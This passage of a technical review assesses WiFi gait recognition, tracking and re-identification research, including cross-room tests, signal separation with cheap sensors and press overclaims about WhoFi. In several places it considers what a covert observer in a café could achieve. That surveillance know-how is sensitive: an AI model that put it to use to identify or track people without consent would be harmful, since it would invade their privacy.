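Six of the volunteers walked in the meeting room again on several days within a week, wearing whatever they had put on that day. Xu and colleagues tested a model on these walks without further training, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on between 2% and 30% of them.

Without fine-tuning, the model kept what the paper calls a reasonable level of accuracy, shown only in a chart. Sound did much better than WiFi. Accuracy dipped after fine-tuning on 2% of the new walks and recovered when more of them were used. Combining WiFi with sound gave worse results than sound alone at every stage.

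Xu and colleagues attribute WiFi's weakness to fabrics, but the clothes and the day changed together, so small changes in the room or the equipment could have caused some of the loss. Testing the same clothes on different days, and different clothes on the same day, would separate the effect of clothes from that of the day. WiPIN provides partial evidence for people standing still. Its accuracy fell when they changed clothes but stayed at about 90% over ten days.

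XGait's result looks much better than the BFId network's in MultiGait, where accuracy fell almost to chance when people returned some months later. But XGait's test was easier, with six candidates instead of 199 and an interval of days instead of months. XGait also had the advantage of spectrograms that leave out the fixed echoes, while the BFId network received the whole channel. The six-person test therefore doesn't show that the clothing problem is small in a large group.

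### A new room

Ten people took part in all three XGait settings. When Xu and colleagues tested a model in a room it had not been trained on, accuracy fell almost to chance, which is 10% for ten people. The paths and the positions of the devices had also changed, as they would for anyone who moved a system to another building.

Accuracy rose steeply once the model had 2% of the walks from the new room. Each person had contributed about 250 walks per room, so 2% is about five walks per person if the percentage refers to all of them. With enough data, the model did better than in the clothing test. Xu and colleagues argue that a room distorts every walk in a consistent way, which a model can learn from a few examples, while clothes vary unpredictably.

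However, as with FuseFi, the labelled examples and the test data came from the same people in the same room. The recovery shows that a system can be set up quickly in a new room, but not that the same labels would still work a month later.

WiWho has the same problem as XGait. In the CrossSense experiments, Zhang, Tang and colleagues retested it with six people. Its accuracy was 75 to 87% when they trained and tested it at the same site, but below 25% when the training walks came from the other site. Random guessing among six people would give 17%.

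Bhatia and colleagues found a similar drop in 2026 using WiMANS, a public dataset that covers three rooms and includes activities other than walking. Each three-second recording contained between zero and five of six enrolled people, and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about whether each of the six was present. Their model averaged 95% when it was trained and tested in the same rooms. After training on two rooms, it was right in 14 to 28% of recordings from the third. Two rooms were evidently too few for the model to learn what stays the same about a person from room to room.

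EIGait, a system published in 2025, was designed to be independent of the environment. *EIGait Dataset* (Li, 2024) describes recordings of eight people in four indoor environments, made with a single transmitter and receiver. Each person walked ten times in each of 24 directions. That makes 1,920 walks, which matches the total Xu and colleagues list, so the directions were probably divided among the four rooms rather than repeated in each. If so, testing on an unseen room would also mean testing on unseen directions, which is demanding. But with only eight candidates, even a high score would be weak evidence that the system could identify people in a building with 50 regular occupants.

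High scores on data from several rooms can also mislead. Custance and colleagues report 96.1% for ten people on a dataset called MultiEnvironment, but such a figure measures transfer to a new room only if the test room was left out of training.

### Measuring movement relative to the body

One remedy is to calculate the body's speed and direction from the Doppler shifts and give the model those instead. This requires at least two links at different angles, because many combinations of speed and direction produce the same shift on a single link.

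If a second receiver is placed so that its line to the transmitter is at right angles to the first, and Ana is again two metres from each line, the first link responds only to her movement away from the first line, and the second only to her movement along it. If she walks diagonally, both links measure 1.3 m/s. Dividing each measurement by 1.41, the combined length of the two arrows at that point, gives 0.92 m/s in each direction, and therefore a speed of 1.3 m/s at 45 degrees. If she walks parallel to the first line, the links measure 0 and 1.84 m/s, which again gives a speed of 1.3 m/s. Once the software rotates the axes so that "forward" is the direction she is walking, the two walks look the same.

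GaitID and its successor *GaitSense* (2021) do this for the whole body. They estimate a body-coordinate velocity profile, a single pattern of forward and sideways speeds for the legs as well as the torso that would produce the spectrograms from all the links. GaitSense also corrects for walking speed, which may discard a useful clue to identity.

The operator has to know where the devices are and estimate the walker's position and heading. For a new site, GaitSense also needs some labelled walks, though it reduces the number by reusing a model from elsewhere and creating artificial variations of the recordings. *Wi-PIGR* (2022) uses an extra receiver to record movement at right angles and averaged 77.15% for 50 people on arbitrary paths. This is stronger than GaitSense's 76% for 11 people, but it applies to new paths and not necessarily to new rooms.

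When Xu and colleagues tried a similar velocity profile, it generally did worse than plain spectrograms and lost more accuracy on unseen paths. The profile removes the effect of the path, but errors in the walker's estimated position cause errors in the speeds. In a cluttered home, where positions are harder to estimate, these errors may outweigh the benefit.

### Translating walks from one room to another

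Zhang, Tang and colleagues left the walks as they were and tried to predict what they would have looked like in another room. CrossSense does this in four steps:

1. A group of volunteers walks in both the original room and the new one.
2. A neural network with seven hidden layers learns to convert the features of a walk in the original room, such as its average strength and main frequencies, into the features of the same person's walk in the new room.
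3. The network converts the stored walks of the people to be identified, who need not have visited the new room.
4. The system trains its identification models on these artificial walks.

The volunteers in step 1 need not be the people the system will later identify. For the first new site, 50 volunteers each walked about ten times in each room. Collecting walks and gestures from 50 people took about 14 hours per room. For a further site, the researchers started from the existing network and needed only about a quarter as many recordings.

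When WiWho and WifiU had to tell six people apart in a new room, they were right about 20% of the time if they used walks from the old room directly. With converted walks, they were right more than 75% of the time, and in most cases more than 80%. The full CrossSense system, which also chooses among ten identification models for each walk, averaged more than 80% for 100 people.

The six-person test is the cleaner one, because the conversion network was tested on people whose recordings had not been used to train it. There were only 100 volunteers, so the 100-person test could keep training and test subjects separate only if the researchers trained several networks and rotated the volunteers between them. Everyone walked in one direction along a straight line, with the devices at most two metres apart, so the test changed the room but kept the path nearly constant. Xu and colleagues add that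 access to the recordings is restricted, which makes the result hard to check.

The procedure is laborious but practical for an office with 50 willing employees. A covert observer would have to get dozens of people to walk in both places and know which walks belonged to the same person.

### Hiding the room from the network

Another approach trains the network to produce features that reveal who is walking but not which room they are in. The designers add a second classifier that tries to name the room from the features. Training then minimises

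L = L_person − α · L_room

where L_person is the loss for naming the walker, L_room is the loss for naming the room, and α sets how much the room matters. The second classifier tries to lower L_room while the rest of the network tries to raise it. With three equally common rooms, the ideal outcome is that the classifier can only guess, which gives a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10.

This is called adversarial training. It needs recordings from at least two rooms, with each recording labelled by room. The operator can include walks from the new room without knowing who made them, because L_person can be calculated using only the rooms where the walkers are known. The method would suit an observer who can record passers-by but cannot name them.

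The training data must include the same people walking in several rooms. If all of Ana's walks were recorded in one room and all of Ben's in another, anything that distinguishes Ana from Ben also identifies the room, so a network trained to remove information about the room must also remove what distinguishes the two people. Even with several rooms, the network learns to ignore only the differences among those rooms, and a new room may differ in other ways.

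In *Towards environment-independent behavior-based user authentication using WiFi*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried to verify people from their everyday activities wherever they were. It is hard to say how much hiding the room from the model helps with gait, because none of the five models in the XGait benchmark uses adversarial training. An adversarial model would have to beat the near-chance result for a new room, on the same ten people and without labels from that room.

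### A few labelled walks from the new room

Fine-tuning is simpler than any of these remedies, and the XGait result makes it look very effective. But it is unclear how much the model gains from its earlier training. If five labelled walks per person are enough to train a new model from scratch, the walks from the old room are of little use.

Bhatia and colleagues compared three ways of using recordings from the new room: training a model on them alone, fine-tuning a model already trained on the other two rooms, and training a fresh model on recordings from all three rooms. With 15 recordings from the new room, the model trained on all three rooms was right 31 to 36% of the time, against 14 to 18% for the model trained on the new recordings alone. The advantage stayed at 10 to 15 points until they used 5% of the new room's data and had disappeared by 50%. With 376 recordings, the model trained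 on all three rooms was right 82 to 93% of the time, depending on the room and frequency band.

Fine-tuning was barely better than starting from scratch. Bhatia and colleagues did not adjust its settings much, so more tuning might have helped, and their task differs from recognising a lone walker. But Xu and colleagues describe no model trained only on the new room's walks, so the steep rise in XGait could have come largely from those walks rather than from the earlier training. FreeSense supports this reading, since it reached 75% for six people with ten training walks each and no earlier data.

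Systems that compare recordings by measuring how similar they are can also work from a few labelled examples. *SimID*, published in 2025, does this to recognise people under new conditions. The approach can reduce the number of labels but still needs some.

None of these results uses BFI, and nobody seems to have published a test of BFI identification in a room not used in training. A model moved to a new room without new labels would probably do poorly, because the BFId network failed when only the receiver's position changed. The velocity method can't be used with BFI either, because feedback reports arrive too slowly to record a walker's Doppler shifts. An attacker using BFI would probably have to collect labelled walks in each new room.

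### Who can label the walks

A system that relies on fine-tuning can work in a new place only if someone there can label some walks with the walker's identity. At home this is easy because each resident can walk through the hall a few times. In an office, an employer could match recordings to entry-badge times. A café owner with a camera over the door could label regular customers, though the camera would already identify them more reliably than the WiFi.

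An observer without a camera could use phone addresses as labels, as in the BFId scenario, but only if a phone keeps the same address over several visits and the observer can tell which person in range is carrying it.

Labelled recordings also go out of date. After Zhang, Tang and colleagues moved chairs and tables near their devices, they had to update their gesture recogniser with 50 new recordings, which took about four minutes with a cooperative volunteer. A café would have to repeat this whenever the furniture, the season or the access point changed, and it could not ask its customers to make new recordings.

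The alternatives replace the labels with other information that is also hard to get. CrossSense needs people who have walked in both places, and XModal-ID (Korany, Karanam and colleagues, 2019) needs video of the person to be found. Without such information, a model trained on Ana's walks at home would not recognise her in an unfamiliar building. To collect labelled walks there, the observer would first have to recognise her by some other means.

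## Several people at once and cheap hardware

Even with labelled walks from the right room, a system has to cope with other people moving there. In most of the tests described so far, one volunteer walked through an otherwise still room, but café customers often arrive in pairs or groups. When several people walk at once, their echoes add up in the same measurement. The system has to separate the echoes, or learn to recognise people from the combined signal, before it can identify anyone.

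### Two walkers in one measurement

If Ana and Ben are both moving, the formula for the channel gains a term:

h(f, t) = h_s(f) + A_1 · e^(−j2πf·d_1(t)/c) + A_2 · e^(−j2πf·d_2(t)/c)

The receiver measures only the total, h, and not how much of it came from each person.

Doppler shifts sometimes separate the two. If Ana walks away from both devices at 1.3 m/s and Ben walks towards them at the same speed, her torso lowers the frequency by 46 Hz and his raises it by 46 Hz, so a spectrogram that distinguishes approach from departure shows two traces. If both walk away at that speed, the traces overlap. Even if Ben walks more slowly and his torso trace lies at 35 Hz, Ana's lower legs pass through 35 Hz twice in every step, and the stronger reflection from his torso can mask them there. Amplitude alone can't separate them even when they walk in opposite directions, because the amplitude at a single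 antenna ripples at 46 Hz in both cases.

Antennas in different positions help because each one receives a different mixture. Let a and b be the ripples that Ana and Ben cause at one moment, and suppose that two antennas measure

x₁ = a + 0.5b

x₂ = 0.5a + b

Then a = (x₁ − 0.5x₂) / 0.75, and an error of 0.1 in x₁ changes the estimate of a by 0.13. If Ana and Ben walk close together, the antennas receive nearly the same mixture. If 0.5 becomes 0.9, for example, the divisor shrinks to 0.19, and the same error changes the estimate by 0.53.

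In practice nobody knows the weights. Blind source separation methods estimate them from the recordings alone, and each method needs some assumption about how the original signals differ.

### The ESP32 study

In 2026, Custance and colleagues at the University of Huddersfield tested six separation methods on ESP32 sensors, which use cheap smart-home chips. Ten people aged 20 to 40, carrying no electronic devices, followed taped markings in a 7 by 7 metre laboratory and a 5.4 by 9 metre classroom. The classroom had furniture and other WiFi traffic.

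| Scenario | Room | People | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratory | 1 walking | 30 |
| B | Laboratory | 2 walking | 80 |
| C | Laboratory | 5 walking | 80 |
| D | Classroom | 1 walking | 30 |
| E | Classroom | 2 walking | 80 |
| F | Classroom | 5 walking | 80 |
| G | Classroom | 10 present, 1 walking at a time | 6 |

These add up to 386 recordings, although the paper's conclusion gives 440. In scenario G the other nine people sat, so the study never had more than five people walking at once.

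The researchers used only the amplitude of 52 subcarriers at three antennas. The distance from transmitter to receiver ranged from 1.4 to 9 metres in the classroom, so the antennas were probably on separate boards around the room.

The software estimates how many signals are mixed together by counting the independent patterns needed to explain 95% of the variation across subcarriers. One walker's torso and legs could produce several patterns, so this count only roughly indicates the number of people. The software then separates the signals and describes each with 22 numbers, such as its spread, main frequency and the correlation between antennas. A support vector machine uses these numbers to identify the person.

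| Method | Assumption about the original signals | Accuracy overall | Laboratory | Classroom | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | They only add, never cancel | 56.0% | 46.7% | 60.0% | 98.4% |
| FastICA | They are statistically independent | 49.3% | 40.0% | 55.6% | 98.4% |
| SOBI | Each has its own pattern over time | 48.0% | 36.7% | 55.6% | 98.4% |
| Tensor decomposition | A few patterns across time and subcarriers make up the whole | 47.3% | 53.3% | 46.7% | 98.8% |
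| Wavelet | They differ in how fast they vary | 42.3% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 97.4% |
| PCA–ICA | They are independent once the data has been compressed | 39.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 98.1% |

If the classifier chose among all ten participants, guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the weakest method detected some information about identity. None of the methods would be accurate enough for a lock or an alarm.

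The ranking is less certain than it looks. Every laboratory accuracy is a multiple of 1/30 and every classroom accuracy is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests about 75 test cases in total. If so, the best method got 42 right and FastICA got 37. Custance and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but with 75 cases the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 11 points either way. For PCA–ICA and the wavelet method, the overall accuracy is also higher than the accuracy in either room, which is impossible if the overall figure covers the same cases.

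Feature overlap is meant to show how far different people's walks occupy the same region of the 22-number space, from 0% for separate regions to 100% for identical ones. Custance and colleagues give no formula for it, and an overlap of 98% is hard to reconcile with a classifier that is right about half the time. Overlap also barely changes with accuracy, and the wavelet method has the lowest overlap but the second-lowest accuracy.

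The paper shows accuracy for the separate scenarios only in a chart. Custance and colleagues write that every method got worse as the number of people rose, and that the drop between two and ten people ranged from 22% for tensor decomposition to 32% for the wavelet method. But the ten-person test consisted of six recordings of one person walking among nine seated people, so it provides little evidence about moving crowds.

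The paper's main table has a column for the same drop. Its values are negative for five of the six methods, which would mean that accuracy improved with more people, but they match the change from laboratory to classroom instead. For FastICA, (40.0 − 55.6) / 40.0 gives the −38.9% in the table.

### Are the sensors to blame?

Custance and colleagues conclude that the sensors are the main limit. Six quite different methods all did poorly, and three antennas with 52 subcarriers over a 20 MHz channel give any method little information.

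Besides the sensors, the six methods shared the same 22 features, the same classifier and the same small set of recordings, any of which could have held them all back. The features are a particular worry. The study measured the average distance between a person's walks and that person's own average, which was about 49 million for tensor decomposition. A distance that large suggests that a few features in large units outweighed the rest. The classifier also compares walks by distance, so if it received the same unscaled features, it would have largely ignored those with small values. Custance and colleagues describe rescaling the raw readings but not the features.

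They also state that variation within one person is 73 to 1,266,000 times the separation between people. Those ratios have no clear meaning because they divide a raw distance by a percentage.

ESP32 sensors can evidently record enough to recognise people who walk alone. In 2025, Custance and colleagues reported 97.9% accuracy for 25 people on the WiStride recordings, which were made with the same kind of chip. In the 2026 study, accuracy for the lone walkers in scenarios A and D is the obvious check on the features and classifier, but it appears only in the chart.

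Missing phase data does not rule out identification either. *Multiple People Identification Through Walls Using Off-the-Shelf WiFi* (Korany, Cai and Mostofi, 2021) also used only signal strength. In its same-person test, described earlier, one walk in each pair came from a person alone in a hallway, and the other from someone walking with one or two others behind a wooden wall.

The receiver had eight antennas in a line about 12 cm long, connected to four laptops with the old Intel cards. The transmitter stood a metre away, so the direct signal was much stronger than any echo. Each echo interferes with the direct signal and makes the received signal strength ripple. The ripple peaks at slightly different moments at neighbouring antennas, depending on the direction the echo comes from. The software uses these delays to work out and track each walker's angle. For each person, it then combines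 the eight signals to favour that person's angle, which gives a separate spectrogram.

The echoes also interfere with one another, but only weakly. If the direct signal has amplitude 1 and two echoes each have amplitude 0.1, interference between the direct signal and each echo changes the received power by up to 0.2, while interference between the two echoes changes it by up to 0.02.

The system was right for 82% of pairs when two people were walking and 83% when three were, while guessing would give 50%. The tests included only six people, and the three-person figure comes from 12 experiments.

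Accuracy held up when the two walkers were only 20 degrees apart as seen from the receiver. Below about 10 degrees, the system cannot separate people who walk in the same direction. Ten degrees is about 0.9 metres at a distance of five metres, so a couple walking side by side to the counter would often merge into one signal. The software discards stretches of walking it cannot separate, so the 82% accuracy covers only the remaining walks. If false alarms and misses were equally common, an 18% error rate would also produce about 180 false alarms among the café's 1,000 daily passers-by.

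The result supports part of the Huddersfield argument. Three antennas scattered around a room, without phase, cannot measure angles the way a line of closely spaced antennas can. But that limit then comes from the number and placement of the antennas, and four laptops with WiFi cards from 2008 were enough to overcome it.

Two gait systems that identify several walkers at once also depend on better separation. Custance and colleagues describe both systems' accuracy as high but give no percentages, so neither can be compared with the 56%. *MUID* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recognised people walking in twos and threes in three environments. It used an antenna array to separate the walkers by angle and struggled when they walked close together. *WiWalk* (Ou, Chen and Deng, 2022) used a network trained to separate the time and frequency patterns of two walkers. Its accuracy fell as the number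 of users rose.

*Wi-Diag* separates the gaits of several people with a single pair of ordinary WiFi devices, but it does so to diagnose abnormal walking, which does not require telling healthy walkers apart.

A model can also skip the separation and train directly on the mixtures, as Bhatia and colleagues did with up to five of their six enrolled people at once. But 50 regular customers form 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, and an observer could record only a small fraction of them.

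### Millimetre-wave WiFi

Some WiFi equipment also works at around 60 GHz, where the wavelength is 5 mm, about an eleventh of that at 5.31 GHz. Shorter waves let a small antenna array distinguish directions more finely. *Beyond Sub-6 GHz* (Bhat, Karnaukh and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to compare the two bands for recognising people. Twenty people walked one at a time along a straight path while 5 GHz and 60 GHz devices recorded simultaneously.

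The 60 GHz devices could deliver only about 10 measurements a second, while the 5 GHz devices delivered 200. The researchers also tested the 5 GHz data thinned to 10 measurements a second. They cut the recordings into five-second pieces and trained 160 versions of several kinds of network on each set. Before training, they subtracted a reading of the empty room, which is called background subtraction.

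| Accuracy with background subtraction | 60 GHz, 10 a second | 5 GHz, 10 a second | 5 GHz, 200 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 160 versions | 91.2% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| Average of the 64 versions without an LSTM | 91.5% | 85.8% | 90.1% |
| Best single version | 96.3% | 93.0% | 96.3% |

At the same measurement rate, 60 GHz was about seven points better on average. The poor average for 5 GHz at 200 measurements a second comes mostly from the LSTMs, which had to process 1,000 readings per piece. Without the LSTMs, the gap nearly closes, and the best versions tie. The 60 GHz signal kept a clear advantage when the researchers trained on less than 30% of the data.

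The frequency may not explain the whole advantage. The 60 GHz equipment used two pairs of devices at right angles, with 30 antenna elements each, while the 5 GHz recordings came from a single link. The second viewpoint alone could account for several points of the advantage.

These tests are also short and easy. The 60 GHz recordings contain 26,000 readings per pair of devices, or about 43 minutes in total, so each person apparently contributed a single two-minute session. Training and test segments would then come from the same session. At 10 measurements a second, the networks probably learned how each body altered the signal along the path, as the BFId network seems to have done.

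Millimetre waves look more promising for groups. *Gait Recognition for Co-Existing Multiple People Using Millimeter Wave Sensing* (Meng, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reported 90% accuracy for people walking alone and 88% for five people together. The system used radar, which measures distance and direction far more finely than a WiFi link but which cafés do not normally have. Walls also block 60 GHz signals much more than ordinary WiFi, so the band is a poor choice for an observer outside the building.

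### What a busy café adds

Stationary furniture does not seem to reduce accuracy much. Korany and colleagues reported 81% accuracy in a lounge with couches and 82% in a conference room full of tables, compared with 78% in a roofed outdoor area. In the ESP32 study, five of the six methods did better in the furnished classroom than in the bare laboratory.

Moving furniture could be a problem, especially at 60 GHz, where one of the networks that Bhat and colleagues tested was 85% accurate with background subtraction and 29% accurate without it. At 5 GHz the subtraction made little difference. It relies on a reading of the empty room, which in a café would go out of date whenever someone moved a chair and could be retaken only after closing time. Nobody seems to have measured how accuracy changes while people are moving chairs around someone who is walking.

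There is little evidence on interference. In *Gait and Respiration-Based User Identification Using Wi-Fi Signal*, Wang, Li and colleagues combined walking with breathing, arguing that systems based on only one of them do not resist interference well. The ESP32 classroom had other WiFi traffic, but Custance and colleagues did not test the same room without it. Accuracy was higher in the classroom, but other differences between the rooms could have masked a loss from interference.

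Irregular traffic leaves gaps in the data because a receiver can measure the channel only when a device transmits. A phone loading a web page sends a burst of packets and then almost nothing while its owner reads, so the receiver may get few measurements of a person who crosses the room in four seconds. The laboratory studies avoided this problem. Korany and colleagues sent 1,000 packets a second, and the ESP32 recordings were missing less than 2% of samples, which the software replaced with neighbouring values.

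No published test of gait recognition appears to use the traffic that customers' own devices produce. The closest evidence comes from the comparison using thinned 5 GHz recordings. One network's accuracy, without background subtraction, fell from 96.3% to 86.7% when the rate dropped from 200 to 10 measurements a second. Those 10 were still evenly spaced, and accuracy would probably be lower with bursts separated by gaps of a second or more.

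Anyone with the café's password could get around part of the problem by joining the network and doing what Bhat and colleagues did. They had a laptop send a steady stream of small test messages to the access point and measured the channel from its replies. This works for CSI, but BFI still depends on the access point requesting reports.

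## Following a walker's position and linking sightings between places

News reports often say that WiFi can "track" people, which can mean two different things. A system can follow a body around a room, updating its position several times a second, without knowing whose body it is. It can also recognise that recordings made in different places, perhaps a week apart, show the same person, which is called re-identification. Following a body relies on geometry and needs no enrolled people. Re-identification depends on a characteristic of the person that stays the same from place to place, and the near-chance results in new rooms suggest that most models do not rely on one.

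### From echo length to position

Each pair of transmitter and receiver measures how fast the walker's echo is getting longer or shorter. If the walker is at position x, the length of the echo's route for pair l is

d_l = |x − T_l| + |x − R_l|

where T_l and R_l are the positions of the transmitter and the receiver. Its rate of change is

r_l = a_l · v

where v is the walker's velocity and a_l is, as before, the sum of the length-1 arrows that point to the walker from the two devices. The software reads r_l from the torso's Doppler shift.

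Finding the velocity again takes at least two pairs. Suppose a room has a transmitter at (0, 0), one receiver at (6, 0) and another at (0, 4), all in metres, and Ana is at (3, 4). The arrow to her from the transmitter is (0.6, 0.8), the arrow from the first receiver is (−0.6, 0.8) and the arrow from the second is (1, 0). Adding them in pairs gives

a₁ = (0, 1.6) and a₂ = (1.6, 0.8)

If the torso shift is +14.2 Hz on the first pair and −26.9 Hz on the second, then at a wavelength of 5.65 cm the first route is shortening by 0.80 m/s and the second is lengthening by 1.52 m/s. The two equations are

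1.6 · v_y = −0.80

1.6 · v_x + 0.8 · v_y = 1.52

The solution is v_x = 1.2 and v_y = −0.5, a speed of 1.3 m/s. A tenth of a second later Ana should be at (3.12, 3.95). The software recalculates the arrows for that point, reads the next pair of shifts and solves again, about 40 times for a four-second walk.

With more than two pairs, the equations usually disagree slightly because of measurement errors. Xu and colleagues, who used three receivers in their XGait recordings, take the velocity that fits all the pairs best:

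v = (AᵀWA)⁻¹ AᵀW r

The rows of A are the arrows a_l, r is the list of measured rates, and W gives more weight to the more reliable pairs.

The method needs a known starting position, because Doppler shifts reveal movement and not location. It also needs the coordinates of every device. If the software wrongly placed Ana at (3, 3), the same two shifts would give a velocity of about (1.05, −0.57), and after four seconds the error in her position would have grown from 1 m to about 1.4 m.

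### Accuracy in three rooms

Xu and colleagues checked their tracker against a camera. Printed markers in the room gave the camera's position, and a program located the walker's feet in each video frame and projected them onto the floor. They tested walks by three men and one woman, one person at a time, and gave the tracker the starting point of each walk. For comparison, they ran the same calculation on echoes of a 19 kHz tone, and on WiFi and sound together.

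| Setting | Walks | WiFi estimates within 1 m | Sound estimates within 1 m | Walks on which WiFi plus sound beat WiFi alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 2,157 | about 90% | about 70% | 25% |
| Home | 400 | under 75% | lower than WiFi | 38% |
| Meeting room | 400 | about 45% | about 40% | 71% |

These percentages are somewhat easier to reach than they look because the walker's starting position is known. On a straight 5.2 m walk, an estimate that stayed at the starting marker would be within 1 m of the walker for the first 19% of the way. The meeting-room figure is well above 19%, but a system that is more than a metre off over half the time could not reliably tell which of two neighbouring café tables someone had sat down at.

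The home figure may also be too favourable. Walls and furniture hid parts of some paths from the camera, so Xu and colleagues could provide accurate positions for only two of the five groups of paths there. The tracker was probably not tested on the paths with the most obstructions.

WiFi was better than sound at following people but worse at identifying them on unfamiliar paths. Following someone requires only the torso's strong trace, while identifying them also draws on the weaker traces of the legs, which sound waves capture in more detail because they are shorter. This helps explain why a system can roughly locate a person without identifying them.

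The tracker also needs no recordings of the person it follows. Someone who moves it to another building has to measure the device positions there but doesn't have to collect labelled walks. But like the velocity profiles described earlier, it doesn't work with BFI.

If a camera or badge reader identified Ana at the door, a tracker could keep her name attached to her position as she crossed the room. If she left the room, or passed so close to Ben that the software confused their echoes, the track would end and the system would have to recognise her again from her signal.

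### Early attempts to recognise someone again

Avola, Cinque and colleagues (2019) seem to have been the first to use CSI for re-identification, in *Wi-Fi Passive Person Re-Identification Based on Channel State Information*. They placed a router and a desktop computer on either side of a space and recorded 50 people. Each person stood facing the router, stood facing away from it, and walked between the devices in each direction. They recorded each of these three times, for three seconds each time, which gave 300 walking recordings totalling 15 minutes.

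The researchers reduced each packet to its signal-to-noise ratios and trained a small neural network on them. Its rank-1 accuracy, the share of tests in which it ranked the right person first, was 97% for people standing and 91% for people walking.

Despite its title, the study tested closed-set identification of the 50 people the network had trained on. The paper describes a method for different indoor environments but gives no result for a room left out of training. It also does not explain how the researchers divided the recordings, so packets from one three-second recording may have gone into both training and testing. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can recognise someone in another place.

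In a much more demanding test, *XModal-ID* (Korany, Karanam and colleagues, 2019) compared WiFi recordings from one place with video from another.

The system first turns the video into an imaginary WiFi recording:

1. A program fits a three-dimensional mesh to the person's body in each video frame.
2. The software moves the mesh along a straight line away from an imaginary transmitter and receiver.
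3. It discards the points on the body that either device could not "see", calculates the echo from each remaining point and adds the echoes to the direct signal.
4. It converts the result into a spectrogram.

The calculation in step 3 is

s(t) = g(T, R) + Σ_m A_m · G_m · g(T, x_m) · g(x_m, R)

Here g(x, y) describes how a wave weakens and shifts in phase as it travels from x to y, so the first term is the direct signal. Each term in the sum is the echo from one point x_m on the body. A_m is larger for big surfaces such as the torso, and G_m is larger when the surface is angled to reflect the wave towards the receiver.

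The software searches the real WiFi recording for a stretch of at least three seconds in which the person walks steadily away from the devices. This matches the imaginary walk, so the system doesn't need the person's full path. It then compares the real and imaginary spectrograms on 12 features, including torso speed, stride length and the rhythm of the steps. A small neural network turns the 12 differences into a score for how likely the two are to show the same person.

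Korany and colleagues trained this network on ten people in two areas and tested it on eight other people in five other areas. In three of those five areas, the devices were behind a wall of plywood or drywall. A wall weakens the echo, but the speeds of the torso and legs can still be measured as long as the echo is stronger than the noise.

The system correctly identified whether a video and a WiFi recording were of the same person in 85% of 2,256 pairs. When it ranked eight candidate videos for one WiFi recording, the right person came first 75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and was in the top three 97% of the time.

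This is good evidence that some features of a person's walk carry over from one place to another, since neither the people nor the WiFi areas appeared in the training data. The same laboratory's later same-person test, which used no video, also supports this.

The conditions were favourable, however. One person walked at a time, in most areas in a straight line for at least seven metres. The researchers placed the transmitter and receiver 1.5 m apart, and the devices exchanged 2,000 packets a second. There were also only eight candidates. By the earlier formula for independent rivals, accuracy would fall from 75% with eight candidates to 13% with 50. That formula tends to overstate the decline, and nobody has tested accuracy with 50.

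Korany and colleagues also had to allow for people walking at different average speeds in different places, since someone who strolls down a corridor and hurries across a lobby could otherwise look like two people. For one group of features, they shifted the two spectrograms so that the torso speeds matched, then compared only how the other body parts moved relative to the torso.

### How WhoFi works

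*WhoFi*, a 2025 paper from La Sapienza University in Rome, drew far more press attention. Two of its researchers had also worked on the 2019 study of 50 people. This time the network produces an embedding, which the paper calls a signature, instead of choosing from a list of names.

The input is a sequence of CSI amplitudes, with 342 values per packet, one for each of 114 subcarriers at three antennas. A single-layer transformer condenses the recording into one vector. A final layer reduces the number of dimensions and scales the result to length 1, producing the recording's signature. The similarity of two recordings is the dot product of their signatures, which is 1 when the signatures are identical.

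Training uses what is called an in-batch negative loss. The software draws eight people at a time and takes two recordings of each, one for a "query" list and one for a "gallery" list. It then computes the similarity of every query to every gallery recording, which gives a table of eight rows and eight columns. The loss for row i is

L_i = −ln( e^(s_ii) / Σ_j e^(s_ij) )

where s_ii is the similarity of a person's two recordings and the other entries in the row compare that person with the other seven. With only Ana, Ben and Chloe in the batch, Ana's query might have a similarity of 0.9 to her own gallery recording, 0.4 to Ben's and 0.1 to Chloe's. The fraction is then 0.49 and the loss 0.72. Training lowers it by raising 0.9 and reducing the other two values. The triplet loss compares each walk with one other person at a time, whereas this method uses everyone else in the batch.

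The transformer reached a rank-1 accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 84.5% for an LSTM that reads the sequence in both directions and 77.7% for an ordinary LSTM. Removing outliers from the signal lowered the transformer's accuracy to 93.0%. The researchers suggest that this step also removed variations that help distinguish people.

The paper attributes the signature to how radio waves interact with bones, organs and body composition. Its experiment can't test this, because the people were walking and dressed, so the network could have used their gait, clothes or position instead.

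### Fourteen people and no new room

All of WhoFi's results come from NTU-Fi and its 14 people, among whom guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

The number of rooms is less certain. *WhoFi* mentions a single test area, while *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (2025) lists a laboratory and a cubic office. *SenseFi* (2022), the benchmark that introduced the dataset, describes three room layouts for a companion set of activity recordings, but for the identification recordings it describes only three outfits. By any of these accounts there were at most two rooms, and *WhoFi* reports no test on a room left out of training.

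*SenseFi* also confirms that everyone in WhoFi's test set had appeared in its training set, as the sizes of the two sets had suggested. It reports results for ordinary closed-set classifiers trained on the same split of the data. These can name only people they were trained on, and the best one named the walker correctly 99.4% of the time.

Press reports went well beyond this. TweakTown ran the headline *Scientists prove WiFi signals can be used to track you from location to location*. According to *I'm Sensing a Disturbance in the Wi-Fi*, the system stayed effective when people moved to new surroundings. The experiment included no second network and no such move. The claim probably comes from the paper's introduction, which defines re-identification as matching a person across different times or locations. That is the goal of the field, and the reports seem to have taken it for a result.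 The British site ISPreview was more careful, calling the WhoFi research a starting point that still had to be made to work outside the laboratory.

A high score on recordings from one place may also depend on when each person was recorded. Bhatia and colleagues tested their Argus model on 154 people. In 61.9% of its errors on six-second recordings, the model chose the person whose participant number was directly before or after the right one, compared with about 1.3% if the errors were random.

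Bhatia and colleagues list the order of collection, the structure of the sessions and similarity between participants as possible causes. If the numbers follow the order in which people came, the model may have partly recognised the state of the room or equipment at the time. A system that relied on this to link sightings would fail if the second sighting was on another day.

### Between buildings

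No 2026 study seems to have tested whether WiFi can link people between buildings. The closest tests are XGait's, with ten people in three rooms, and Argus's, in a third room, and both models did badly until they were given labelled recordings from the new room. A proper test would leave the test subjects out of training, record them in one building, record them again in another on a later day with other devices, and use no labels from the second building.

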